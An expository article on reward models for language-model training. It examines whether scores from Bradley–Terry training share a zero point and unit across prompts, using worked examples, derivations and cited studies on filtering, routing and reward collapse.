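# Whether reward-model scores can be compared across prompts and option sets

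## What a reward score is and which decisions depend on comparing scores

A reward model takes a message to a chatbot and a reply, and outputs one number meant to track how good the reply is. Companies that build large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) use these scores to train models, choose among several draft answers and decide which data to keep. Most reward models learn only from comparisons between replies to the same question. This training doesn't guarantee that a score of 3 means the same thing on two different questions, or that a reply scoring 3 on one is better than a reply scoring 1 on the other. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they ask whether a brain records what a reward is worth or only how it ranks among the rewards on offer.

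### From preferences to a number

Researchers call the message a prompt and the reply a response, or sometimes a completion. A preference pair is one prompt and two responses to it, with a label showing which response a human annotator (or another model) picked as better. The picked response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with such judgements, explains how developers turn preference pairs into a scorer. They start from an existing language model, which normally outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, and attach a small extra layer, the "head", that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They run both responses of a pair through this network and adjust its weights so that the chosen response comes out higher than the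 rejected one. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores predict an even split among annotators. A difference of 1 predicts that 73 percent will prefer the higher-scored response, and a difference of 3 predicts 95 percent. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices annotators made. That probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it.

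Lambert makes this point about differences early in his chapter on reward models, but later he sums up the output of such a model as the answer to "How good is this whole answer?" That summary matches how practitioners tend to read the score, but it does not quite fit his earlier point about what the training data can support.

Some reward models learn from ratings instead of pairs. An annotator grades each response separately, say from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and the model learns to reproduce the grade. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of using reward models to select data, mainly tests three models trained on pairs and three trained on ratings. Ratings at least give training a common scale for all prompts, but whether the trained model keeps to that scale has to be measured.

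An LLM judge does the same job without a special head. It is an ordinary language model instructed to score or compare responses. In the well-known instructions from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, the judge reads a user's question and two answers, writes a short explanation, and then picks one answer or declares a tie. Other judges rate one response at a time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, tested general-purpose language models both ways, asking them to pick the best of four responses or to rate a single response, and reported whichever method worked better for each model. A judge's ratings can be coarse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten one-digit ratings per response from each of two commercial models, and 27 percent of same-prompt pairs still tied for one judge and 36 percent for the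 other.

### Zero, unit and option set

Measurement theory classifies scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the gap between first and second may be a second or an hour. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero point is a convention. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 0 degrees is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat.

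Within one prompt, a Bradley–Terry score has some claim to being an interval scale, because a difference of 1 stands for the same predicted split of annotators anywhere on the scale. Comparing scores across prompts is harder, because each prompt may have its own zero point and unit size. Even within one prompt, a response's score could also change depending on which other responses are in the option set.

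An example shows how the three differ. Prompt 1 has two responses, A and B, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0. Prompt 2 has responses C and D, with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Someone wants to keep the best two of the four responses.

| Response | Scores as given | Add 2 to prompt 2 | Triple prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (prompt 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B (prompt 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C (prompt 2) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
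| D (prompt 2) | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Best two | A and B | C and A | A and C |

On the scores as given, prompt 1's responses, A and B, take both places. Adding 2 to both scores of prompt 2 changes nothing within either prompt. A still beats B, C still beats D, and the predicted annotator split for each pair is still 73 to 27. But the top two are now A and C, one from each prompt. The 2 is a prompt offset, an amount added to the scores of all responses to one prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski write it as $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c$ may be any function of the prompt alone. If a reward model's offsets are arbitrary, its scores have no shared zero across prompts, and the choice between B and C is arbitrary too. The next section explains formally why training on preference pairs does not determine the offsets.

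Tripling the scores of prompt 2 also preserves each prompt's order and changes the kept pair. The two prompts then differ in unit, meaning how much a score difference of 1 stands for. Comparing C with D can't reveal an added 2, but tripling moves the predicted split on prompt 2 from 73 to 95 percent, so with enough annotators one could find out which version was right. The annotators' choices would show how consistently people prefer one response, which is an uncertain guide to how far apart the two are in quality. For example, nearly everyone will pick the correctly spelled version of two otherwise identical emails, even though the gap in quality is small.

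A response's score can also depend on the option set, the collection of responses being compared. Suppose a third response to prompt 1 is added, and it is much better than A and B. A reward model that reads each response alone (pointwise scoring) still outputs 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, because the third response is not in its input. A judge that reads all three at once (joint scoring) may well give A a lower score than before. Pointwise scoring does not entirely remove the influence of the option set, because the annotators who supplied the training labels saw their options side by side.

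### Which decisions need which comparison

Lambert gives an example from rejection sampling, in which developers generate several responses to each of many prompts, score them all and train further on the best. He takes five prompts with four responses each and compares two selection rules. Keeping the top response for each prompt yields scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the top five overall drops the fifth prompt, because its best response scored only 0.6, and adds a second response from the third prompt, which scored 0.7. This swap is an improvement only if a response scoring 0.7 on the third prompt is really better than one scoring 0.6 on the fifth. Adding 0.15 to every score for the fifth prompt would put its best response back in the top five.

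The per-prompt rule relies on within-prompt ranking, the order a scorer gives to several responses to the same prompt. The overall rule is a form of pooled selection, which keeps the highest-scored responses from a pool that spans many prompts. The other common uses of reward scores can be divided in a similar way.

| Decision | Needs a shared zero? | Needs a shared unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: show the user the top response out of n to one prompt | No | No, order within the prompt is enough |
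| Reinforcement learning with a per-prompt baseline | No | Yes, or some prompts weigh more than others |
| Routing a prompt to the model with the best predicted score | No | Only when the rule trades score against cost |
| Filtering a dataset: keep the top fraction across prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed threshold: accept any response above a set score | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing average scores over different sets of prompts | Yes | Yes |

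Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tabulate how a shared prompt shift affects several of these operations, and the column on zeros matches their table where the two overlap. The entries on reinforcement learning, routing and units follow from how each decision uses the scores.

Developers first built reward models of language for reinforcement learning. The model in training writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes similar responses more or less likely, in proportion to a number representing how good the response was. When that number is the score minus a baseline for the same prompt, such as the average score of other responses to it, any offset shared by all of that prompt's scores cancels. Differences in scale remain, so if one prompt's scores are three times as spread out as another's, its responses carry three times the weight in training unless the algorithm also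 rescales them.

It is less obvious whether routing depends on comparing scores across prompts. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) wanted to send each prompt to the most suitable of five language models of different sizes before any of them had answered. They trained a predictor of the average score each model would earn on a prompt, and chose the model with the highest predicted score minus a weighted penalty for computing power. An offset shared by all answers to a prompt raises all five predictions equally, so it doesn't change which model is chosen. But the weight sets how much extra computing power a given score gain justifies, and using one weight for all prompts makes sense only if a score difference of 1 is worth the same on each. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also point out that arbitrary offsets could have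 made the average score impossible to predict from the prompt, even in principle, though in practice they could predict it. They also mention cascades, which query models one after another until a scorer rates an answer acceptable. A cascade with a single cut-off score applies a fixed threshold, so it needs scores to have the same zero point on every prompt.

Applying a fixed threshold is the most demanding use of a score, because the cut-off has to keep its meaning on data that nobody had seen when setting it. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the score that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings. For five of the six models, the same cut-off kept a tolerable 26 to 35 percent of the other half, but 46 to 60 percent of the responses in a successor dataset, HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 responses come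 from a different source, so some of the increase may be because they are better. The keep rate alone cannot distinguish better responses from a shift in the scores' zero point.

The evidence on mean scores is clearer because it includes human ratings for comparison. The same paper split 356 HelpSteer2 prompts at the median length and compared mean scores for the two halves. All 17 released scorers gave lower scores on the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings hardly differed (by −0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.08), and for 10 of the 17 scorers the gap was reliably larger than the human one. A team that tests one chatbot on short questions and another on long ones could therefore find a difference in mean score that human raters would not confirm. The paper also gave five chatbots different mixes of prompts in twenty random assignments. Depending on the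 reward model, the ranking by mean score differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the twenty assignments. This particular problem goes away when every chatbot gets the same prompts, because the offsets cancel.

The table's categories don't show which decisions are affected when scores depend on the option set. A judge that scores all n candidates in a single pass can still support a best-of-n choice, although adding a candidate that has no chance of winning might change which one wins. The scores become hard to use when scores from different passes are combined in one list, as in a filtered dataset, or when a fifth candidate arrives after the judge has scored four.

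### What the usual benchmarks leave untested

Developers who want a reward model for any of these purposes generally consult a benchmark, and the common benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt. RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the domains, a reward model earns credit for scoring the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing yields 25 percent. The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues check whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Ties therefore tests the size of score differences as well as their order, but only within a prompt. Choosing a random number for each prompt and adding it to all of that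 prompt's scores would not change the results in any of the six domains.

Another benchmark paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reports how well reward models pick the best of K responses on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Offsets don't affect that figure either. The paper also reports the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores separate good responses from bad ones. Offsets can change this area only if the calculation pools responses to different prompts.

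All of this is acceptable in a test of best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-n performance and give a useful signal for reinforcement learning. They also list data filtering as a use of reward models, but a high place on the leaderboard is incomplete evidence that a model will filter well across prompts. Filtering with two reward models that have identical accuracy on every prompt can produce quite different datasets, and the benchmark can't be used to determine which dataset is better.

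## What training on comparisons fixes and what it leaves free

Suppose an annotator has compared two responses to a prompt $x$ and picked $y_w$ (the winner) over $y_l$ (the loser). The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to that choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training makes the sum of this loss over all the pairs small. Now add a prompt offset $c(x)$ to every score, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

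$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) + c(x) - r(x,y_l) - c(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

$$\text{so } \sigma\big(r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Every predicted choice is the same under $r'$ as under $r$, and so is the loss. The function $c$ could add 5 to the scores for every cookery question and subtract 40 from the scores for every prompt with an odd number of words. Using more annotators, or more careful ones, would not help determine $c$. Longer rankings don't help either. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same invariance holds when annotators rank several responses to a prompt and the loss depends only on score differences.

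Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), explains that when chains of matches connect all the players in a tournament, exactly one constant stays free. Researchers set it by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero or giving one player a score of 0. Training on same-prompt pairs is like running thousands of small tournaments, one per prompt, with no matches between them, so each tournament has its own free constant.

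### Where a trained model's offsets come from

A trained network still outputs a definite score for every response, so its offsets must come from somewhere. A simplified scorer makes the possible sources easier to see:

$$r(x,y) = a \cdot f(x) + b \cdot g(x,y)$$

Here $f$ lists features of the prompt alone, such as its topic and length, and $g$ lists features that vary between responses, such as correctness. The term $a \cdot f(x)$ cancels in every same-prompt difference, so the loss does not depend on the weights $a$, and training leaves them at their initial values. If the developers use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, $a$ shrinks towards zero instead. In either case, $a$ does not reflect whether the answers about medicine are better than the answers about cookery.

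Comparisons do inform the weights $b$. Suppose training gives a correct answer 2 points more than an incorrect one. A prompt whose responses are all correct will then have a higher average score than a prompt whose responses are all incorrect, even though no annotator compared the two prompts. This generalisation is probably the best reason to expect reward scores to be partly comparable across prompts. It works only if correctness adds the same amount to the score on both prompts and $a \cdot f(x)$ doesn't outweigh that effect.

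Real reward models do not separate the two sets of weights. In the usual design, which *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) also uses, the scoring head computes the score from an internal state that carries information about both the prompt and the response. Adjusting the shared layers to widen the score gap on one pair can therefore also shift all the scores for that prompt, or for many prompts, and the loss does not penalise this shift.

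Regularisation can fix the offsets, but only by convention. For example, a ridge penalty on the scores themselves adds a term to the loss proportional to each score squared. For a pair with a gap of $d$, the scores that minimise the penalty are $d/2$ and $-d/2$, so every prompt's scores end up centred on zero, whether its two responses are both excellent or both dreadful.

The free constant also appears in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey, go through the algebra for direct preference optimization (DPO), the best known of these methods. In DPO, a response's score is

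$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels and nobody has to compute it. One might expect probabilities to fix the level anyway, since they must sum to 1 over all possible responses. But a preference pair covers only two of those responses, and probability can drain from both of them into text that nobody compared.

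Li and colleagues measured such a drift. They trained language models on ranked responses, scoring each response by its average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). They isolated the average shift that training had produced in the models' internal states, added it to the untrained model, and recomputed the scores. In the four runs they examined this way, the shift lowered the scores of both chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. A drop of 15 nats divides a probability by more than three million. One model picked the best response in 99.5 percent of held-out lists, yet almost all the text it generated consisted of a single meaningless token repeated over and over.

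This is good evidence that a ranking loss can leave a large common shift uncorrected, but weaker evidence about prompt offsets in reward models. The shift in internal states pointed in nearly the same direction for every prompt, so it need not have created differences between prompts. Li and colleagues also studied language models, not reward models with scalar heads. A control run without any ranking loss developed a shared shift too, so ordinary fine-tuning can start one.

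### A score difference measures agreement

The unit of the score scale has a firmer basis than its zero, because same-prompt comparisons constrain score differences. A difference of 1 predicts a 73 percent majority for the higher-scoring response, or odds of $e$ to 1 (about 2.7 to 1). Relating those odds to quality requires a model of how annotators make mistakes.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, supply one. Each response has a true quality, $q_1$ or $q_2$, and an annotator perceives it with some personal error, then picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) of scale $s$, then

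$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\left(\frac{q_1 - q_2}{s}\right).$$

The Bradley–Terry score gap therefore estimates the quality gap divided by the noise.

| Quality gap | Rater noise $s$ | Fitted score gap | Raters who pick the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

Doubling the noise halves the score gap for the same quality gap. The first and third rows predict identical choices, so we couldn't distinguish a quality gap of 2 among consistent raters from one of 4 among noisier raters, however many votes we collected. This would be harmless if $s$ were the same everywhere, because we could absorb it into the definition of quality. But raters presumably agree more about arithmetic than about poems, in which case a score difference of 1 represents a smaller quality gap on an arithmetic prompt than on a poetry prompt.

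"Noise" here includes real differences in taste as well as carelessness. If half the raters strongly prefer a formal reply and the other half strongly prefer a chatty one, the fitted gap between the scores is 0, although no rater thinks the two replies are equally good. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that recovering the mix of rater types requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise choices.

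Score gaps also depend on the assumed distribution of the errors. Sun and colleagues also give the version with Gaussian errors, the older Thurstone model. The gap for a 95 percent majority is 3 times the gap for a 73 percent majority on the Bradley–Terry scale, and about 2.7 times with Gaussian errors. For a 99.9 percent majority, the gap is 6.9 times as large on the Bradley–Terry scale and 5.0 times with Gaussian errors. So even within one prompt, the claim that equal score differences mean equal steps in quality rests partly on an assumption about errors, and it is least secure where raters almost all agree.

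Complete agreement among raters causes a worse problem. If 9 of 10 raters choose the same response, the best-fitting gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If 99 of 100 do, it is about 4.6. If all of them do, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap fits best. Fang and colleagues give the general condition, which Ford proved in 1957. A unique finite solution exists only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. A single pair with a single label doesn't meet this condition.

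In typical reward modelling, each response takes part in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues note. The score gaps stay finite because the network shares its weights between pairs whose labels conflict, because developers stop training, or because they add a penalty. Fang and colleagues mention that a ridge penalty always ensures that a solution exists. The size of a gap on an easy prompt therefore depends partly on how long developers trained the model.

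Large gaps are also hard to estimate. Sun and colleagues bound the error in a fitted reward difference, and their bound contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is roughly the probability that one response is chosen over the other. The factor is 4 for an even split and 101 for a 99 percent majority. They conclude that annotators should compare responses fairly close in quality.

Changing the loss can stop the divergence. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, penalises the squared distance between the gap $z$ and a target margin, which is 1 in the form Raheja and Pochhi give. If a share $p$ of raters choose the first response, the expected loss is $p(z-1)^2 + (1-p)(z+1)^2$, which has its minimum at $z = 2p - 1$. The gap is now bounded, but it still measures agreement among raters, so a unanimous pair has a gap of 1 and a pair with a 73 percent majority has a gap of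 0.46.

### Linking prompts together

Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. Suppose one of them reads a cookery question with its answer and a medical question with its answer, and decides which question received the better answer. With offsets included, the score difference for this comparison is

$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2) + c(x_1) - c(x_2).$$

The offsets no longer cancel, because adding a constant to only one prompt's scores changes the predicted choice. The annotators' votes therefore now constrain $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$.

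Prompts can be treated as nodes of a graph, with a link between two prompts whenever annotators have compared responses across them. If same-prompt comparisons have already settled the score differences within each prompt, each link gives the difference between two prompts' offsets. Adding the difference between prompts 1 and 2 to the difference between prompts 2 and 3 gives the difference between 1 and 3, which nobody measured directly. Connecting $n$ prompts takes at least $n - 1$ links, and once they are all connected, only one constant for the whole dataset remains free. In the four-response example from the previous section, a well-measured comparison of B with C would be the one link needed.

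The figure of $n - 1$ assumes that each link gives an exact difference. In practice, a link needs a vote share rather than a single vote. If a single vote is the only connection between two parts of the graph, the best-fitting offset for the winning side grows without limit, as it does with a unanimous pair. Errors also build up along a chain. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.3, the difference between two prompts ten links apart has a standard error of about 0.95.

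Choosing the links at random also requires many of them. A random graph becomes connected when it contains roughly a fraction $(\log n)/n$ of all possible links, or about $\tfrac{n}{2}\log n$ links, a threshold that Fang and colleagues cite. One dataset in Sun and colleagues' experiments has 41,876 training prompts. A planned design could connect them with 41,875 links, while random pairing would take around 223,000.

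A network that shares features between prompts may need far fewer comparisons. If the offsets depend only on the 50 weights in $a$, 50 well-chosen comparisons could in principle be enough. But any part of the true offset that those features can't represent will stay wrong.

Annotators comparing answers across prompts also need to be told what "better" means. A perfect answer to a trivial question might beat a decent answer to a serious one if "better" means closer to the best possible answer, but lose if it means more useful to the person asking. The two definitions would produce scores with different zero points, and whoever writes the annotation instructions has to choose between them.

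### The 2024 experiments on cross-prompt annotation

Sun and colleagues proposed cross-prompt comparisons for a different purpose, to get more accurate labels. They assume that the qualities of a model's responses to prompt $x$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and that an annotator correctly labels a pair of responses with qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ with probability $\sigma(\beta \, |q_1 - q_2|)$, where $\beta$ is the annotator's skill. Two responses that a model samples for the same prompt are often close in quality, and the annotator then labels them correctly not much more than half the time.

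The paper gives the share of correct labels as 67.5, 72.5, 77.8 and 84.3 percent when $\beta^2\sigma_x^2$ is 1, 2, 4 and 10. Those percentages fit its formula when $2\beta^2\sigma_x^2$, the variance of the scaled quality difference, has these values instead. The error doesn't affect the argument that labels improve when annotators are more skilled or responses are more varied.

Responses paired across prompts differ more in quality, on average, because prompts have different means. If two prompts both have $\sigma_x = 1$ and their means are 2 apart, the expected gap between responses is 1.13 within a prompt and 2.10 across prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that, averaged over random prompts, cross-prompt pairs have at least as large an expected gap and at least as high a share of correct labels as same-prompt pairs. The label result holds for any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of quality,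 as long as annotator accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

The proof assumes that quality has a common scale across prompts, which is the very point in question. It also assumes that a given gap is equally easy to judge within a prompt and across prompts. That seems unlikely for people, who would have to compare, say, a poem with a mathematical proof. The proof is also in some tension with the paper's own error bound, because wide gaps make it easier to label which response is better but harder to estimate by how much.

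Sun and colleagues experimented with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning, using prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. An existing reward model, which they call the golden reward model, served as the annotator. They added noise to its labels so that errors were more likely when its scores for the two responses were close. They then trained new reward models on 40,000 labels, pairing responses either within a prompt or at random across the whole dataset. They tested each new model by using it to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, then scoring those picks with the golden model.

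Cross-prompt training performed better than same-prompt training on both datasets. Sun and colleagues describe the improvements as substantial, though they show them only in charts. The gain depended on how similar the same-prompt responses were. When each pair consisted of the two middle-ranked of ten responses, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt training helped a great deal. When each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-ranked responses, cross-prompt pairs were less necessary but did no obvious harm. Pairs drawn at random had about the same average score gap as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data are closer to the middle-ranked case.

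These results concern within-prompt ranking, which prompt offsets don't affect, so the test can't show whether cross-prompt training made scores comparable between prompts. If the golden model used as the simulated annotator had arbitrary offsets of its own, its cross-prompt labels would also teach the new models to treat those offsets as differences in quality. Spreading 40,000 random comparisons over roughly 40,000 prompts leaves about one prompt in seven without any, so the comparisons alone couldn't connect all the prompts, and the new models had to rely on shared features to connect the rest.

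One of the paper's training methods, unusually, constrains the zero point of the scores. It trains a classifier to predict, for each response separately, whether that response won its comparison. Adding a constant to both scores changes this loss because it shifts the predicted chance of winning for both the winner and the loser. With same-prompt pairs, a score of zero therefore tends to correspond to winning half the time against other responses to that prompt, so the reference point is definite but differs between prompts. With random cross-prompt pairs, every response is compared with responses from the same overall pool, so the reference point is shared, provided the annotator's judgements across prompts are sound.

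### Reward collapse

Very thorough training on rankings can make the scores for different prompts look alike as an artifact of the loss. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, Song, Cai and colleagues reported that a ranking-based loss gave different prompts an identical distribution of scores in the final phase of training. They traced this to the loss, which ignores the type of prompt.

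A small example shows how it happens. Suppose annotators rank three responses to every prompt, the model's scores must lie between 0 and 1, and the network is flexible enough to fit each prompt separately. Writing $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ for the scores from best to worst, the loss for one prompt is

$$-\log\sigma(s_1 - s_2) - \log\sigma(s_2 - s_3) - \log\sigma(s_1 - s_3).$$

The minimum is at $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 0.5$ and $s_3 = 0$. The expression doesn't depend on the prompt, so the solution is the same for every prompt. On a factual question with two correct answers and one wrong one, where annotators ranked the correct answers by style, the second-best response is correct and scores 0.5. The second-best response also scores 0.5 on a question with one correct answer and two wrong ones, even though it is wrong.

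The exact result holds only when each prompt has a complete ranking, the data don't record how strongly annotators agreed, and training continues until the network fits the rankings almost perfectly. If several annotators rank the same responses and disagree, their vote shares will differ from prompt to prompt, and so will the best-fitting score gaps. If training stops earlier, features that the network shares between prompts can also have more influence on the scores. Song and colleagues proposed letting the loss vary with the prompt and reported that this significantly reduced the collapse.

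A developer could easily mistake matching score distributions across prompts for a common scale. In the three-response example, one who kept every response scoring above 0.9 would keep exactly one per prompt, even if all three were bad.

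## How much of a score reflects the prompt

Training on same-prompt comparisons leaves prompt offsets free, but every released reward model has some particular set of them, and researchers can measure how much its scores move from prompt to prompt. They start by splitting each score into two parts. They take the mean score of several responses to one prompt, then write each response's score as that mean plus a deviation:

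$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

The score $S_{x,i}$ of response $i$ to prompt $x$ is the prompt's mean score $\mu_x$ plus a deviation $\varepsilon_{x,i}$. The ranking of responses within a prompt depends only on the deviations, and adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes only the mean. Because the deviations average zero for each prompt, the variance of all the scores equals the variance of the prompt means plus the average variance within prompts. The between-prompt share is the variance of the prompt means divided by the total variance.

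The four responses from the first section had scores of 2.0 and 1.0 on prompt 1, and 0.5 and −0.5 on prompt 2. The prompt means are 1.5 and 0, and each score is 0.5 from its prompt's mean, so the between-prompt share of the variance is 69 percent. Adding 2 to both scores on prompt 2 raises its mean to 2 and lowers the share to 20 percent, although no same-prompt comparison has changed. A loss based on score differences therefore doesn't determine the between-prompt share, and the size of that share doesn't prove whether the offsets are arbitrary or sound.

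A prompt can have a high mean score because its responses are good, because the reward model adds an offset to every response to that prompt, or because the responses have some feature, such as length, that raises scores on every prompt. The mean alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

When each prompt has only a few responses, chance also makes the prompts' mean scores differ. With four responses per prompt and no real difference between prompts, the means will still account for about 25 percent of the variance in scores. An intraclass correlation corrects for this, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use one to compare released scorers.

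### Predicting the mean from the prompt

Hasanaliyev and colleagues, who built the model router described earlier, first measured how well they could predict a prompt's mean score from the prompt alone. They drew 1,000 prompts from each of four categories, had each of five language models answer every prompt 32 times, and averaged the 32 scores for each model and prompt. They converted each prompt into 1,024 numbers with an off-the-shelf embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning similar numbers. They then fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) on half the prompts to predict the average score from these numbers, and tested it on the other half.

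They repeated this with three small reward models, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives the range of R² over the five language models. R² is the share of variance in the mean scores that the predictions account for. At 0, the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and below 0 they are worse.

| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Instruction following | General chat |
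|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant-RM | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B-RM | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM-RM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

For OpenAssistant-RM, the regression accounts for about half the variance overall and less within every category. Some of the overall figure must come from differences between categories, because a regression that only distinguished coding from chat would still predict any difference between their average scores. Results for the other two reward models are less consistent. GRM-2B-RM's means are easier to predict among coding prompts than overall, but on mathematics prompts the regression predicts almost nothing for four of the five language models.

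These figures describe only the prompt means. The means could be perfectly predictable and still vary much less than the scores within a prompt, so an R² of 0.5 doesn't imply that half of a score reflects the prompt.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues found the predictability somewhat surprising because the loss allows any offset, and they offer two conjectures. Preference datasets usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a reward model may generalise best by using one scale for all prompts. Alternatively, some responses, such as refusals, may get low rewards in the training data whatever the prompt, which would give the scores on different prompts a common structure. They call this speculation and say the question needs closer study.

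Either conjecture would support comparing scores across prompts, but the results could be explained equally well by prompt-dependent offsets that make scores less comparable. In the simplified scorer from the previous section, the term $a \cdot f(x)$ depends on features of the prompt and on weights that training leaves near their starting values. The term is linear in those features, so a linear regression on a prompt embedding can recover it. Adding 3 points to every score on coding prompts, for example, would probably make the means easier to predict but the scores less comparable. Released models may well have offsets of this kind. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found lower scores on long prompts with hardly any matching drop in human ratings, and those lower scores would also be predictable, because a prompt's length is easy to measure.

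The routing experiment also leaves open whether a mean score of 3 on a cookery prompt reflects the same quality as a mean score of 3 on a medical one. Hasanaliyev and colleagues rightly take its success as evidence that their predictions do more than sort prompts into generally good and generally bad ones. When they predicted which of two language models would score higher on a prompt, they did as well as a classifier trained on that particular pair. For two of the three reward models, their router also beat a baseline that knew each prompt's category and always chose the best language model for that category. But routing depends only on differences between language models on the same prompt, so prompt offsets cancel, as the first section explained. A router with accurate predictions therefore makes the same choices whether or not the offsets track quality.

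They also tested routing on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. This reward does have the same zero on every question, and its mean for a question is the share of correct answers. One could test a reward model directly by having it score worked answers to each question, then checking whether the mean score rises with the share of correct answers.

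### The part of a score that depends on the response alone

If the conjecture about refusals is right, a refusal loses points whatever the prompt, so that part of the score has little to do with the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits a reward into a prompt-free component and a prompt-related one. The paper is mainly about how reward models handle unfamiliar material. Standard training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and Mao and colleagues point out that a model may be able to do this by telling the two texts apart without considering the prompt. For example, if annotators usually prefer the longer and more neatly formatted reply, a model that scores only length and formatting will fit most of their choices. It may then do badly on prompts where those features don't matter.

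Mao and colleagues use information theory to define their components. A simpler split, from analysis of variance, shows how a prompt-free component relates to a prompt offset. Suppose a reward model scores two answers, each once with its own question and once with the wrong one.

| | "Canberra" | "Vienna", plus a paragraph of background |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 3 | 2 |
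| What is the capital of Austria? | −1 | 4 |

Scores average 2.5 for the Australian question and 1.5 for the Austrian one, so the Australian question's offset is 1 point higher. They average 1 for the Canberra answer and 3 for the Vienna answer, so the Vienna answer has a prompt-free advantage of 2 points. The rest of each score's variation comes from the fit between question and answer, which adds 1.5 points when an answer is paired with its own question and subtracts 1.5 when it is paired with the other.

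In ordinary use, each answer is scored only with its own question, and the scores are 3 and 4. The Vienna answer scores 1 point more, although both answers are correct and fit their questions equally well. It gains 2 points from its background paragraph and loses 1 to the less favourable offset, but working this out requires the mismatched scores as well as the 3 and the 4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski collect scores like these as one of their diagnostics, by rescoring responses under wrong prompts and under one fixed generic instruction.

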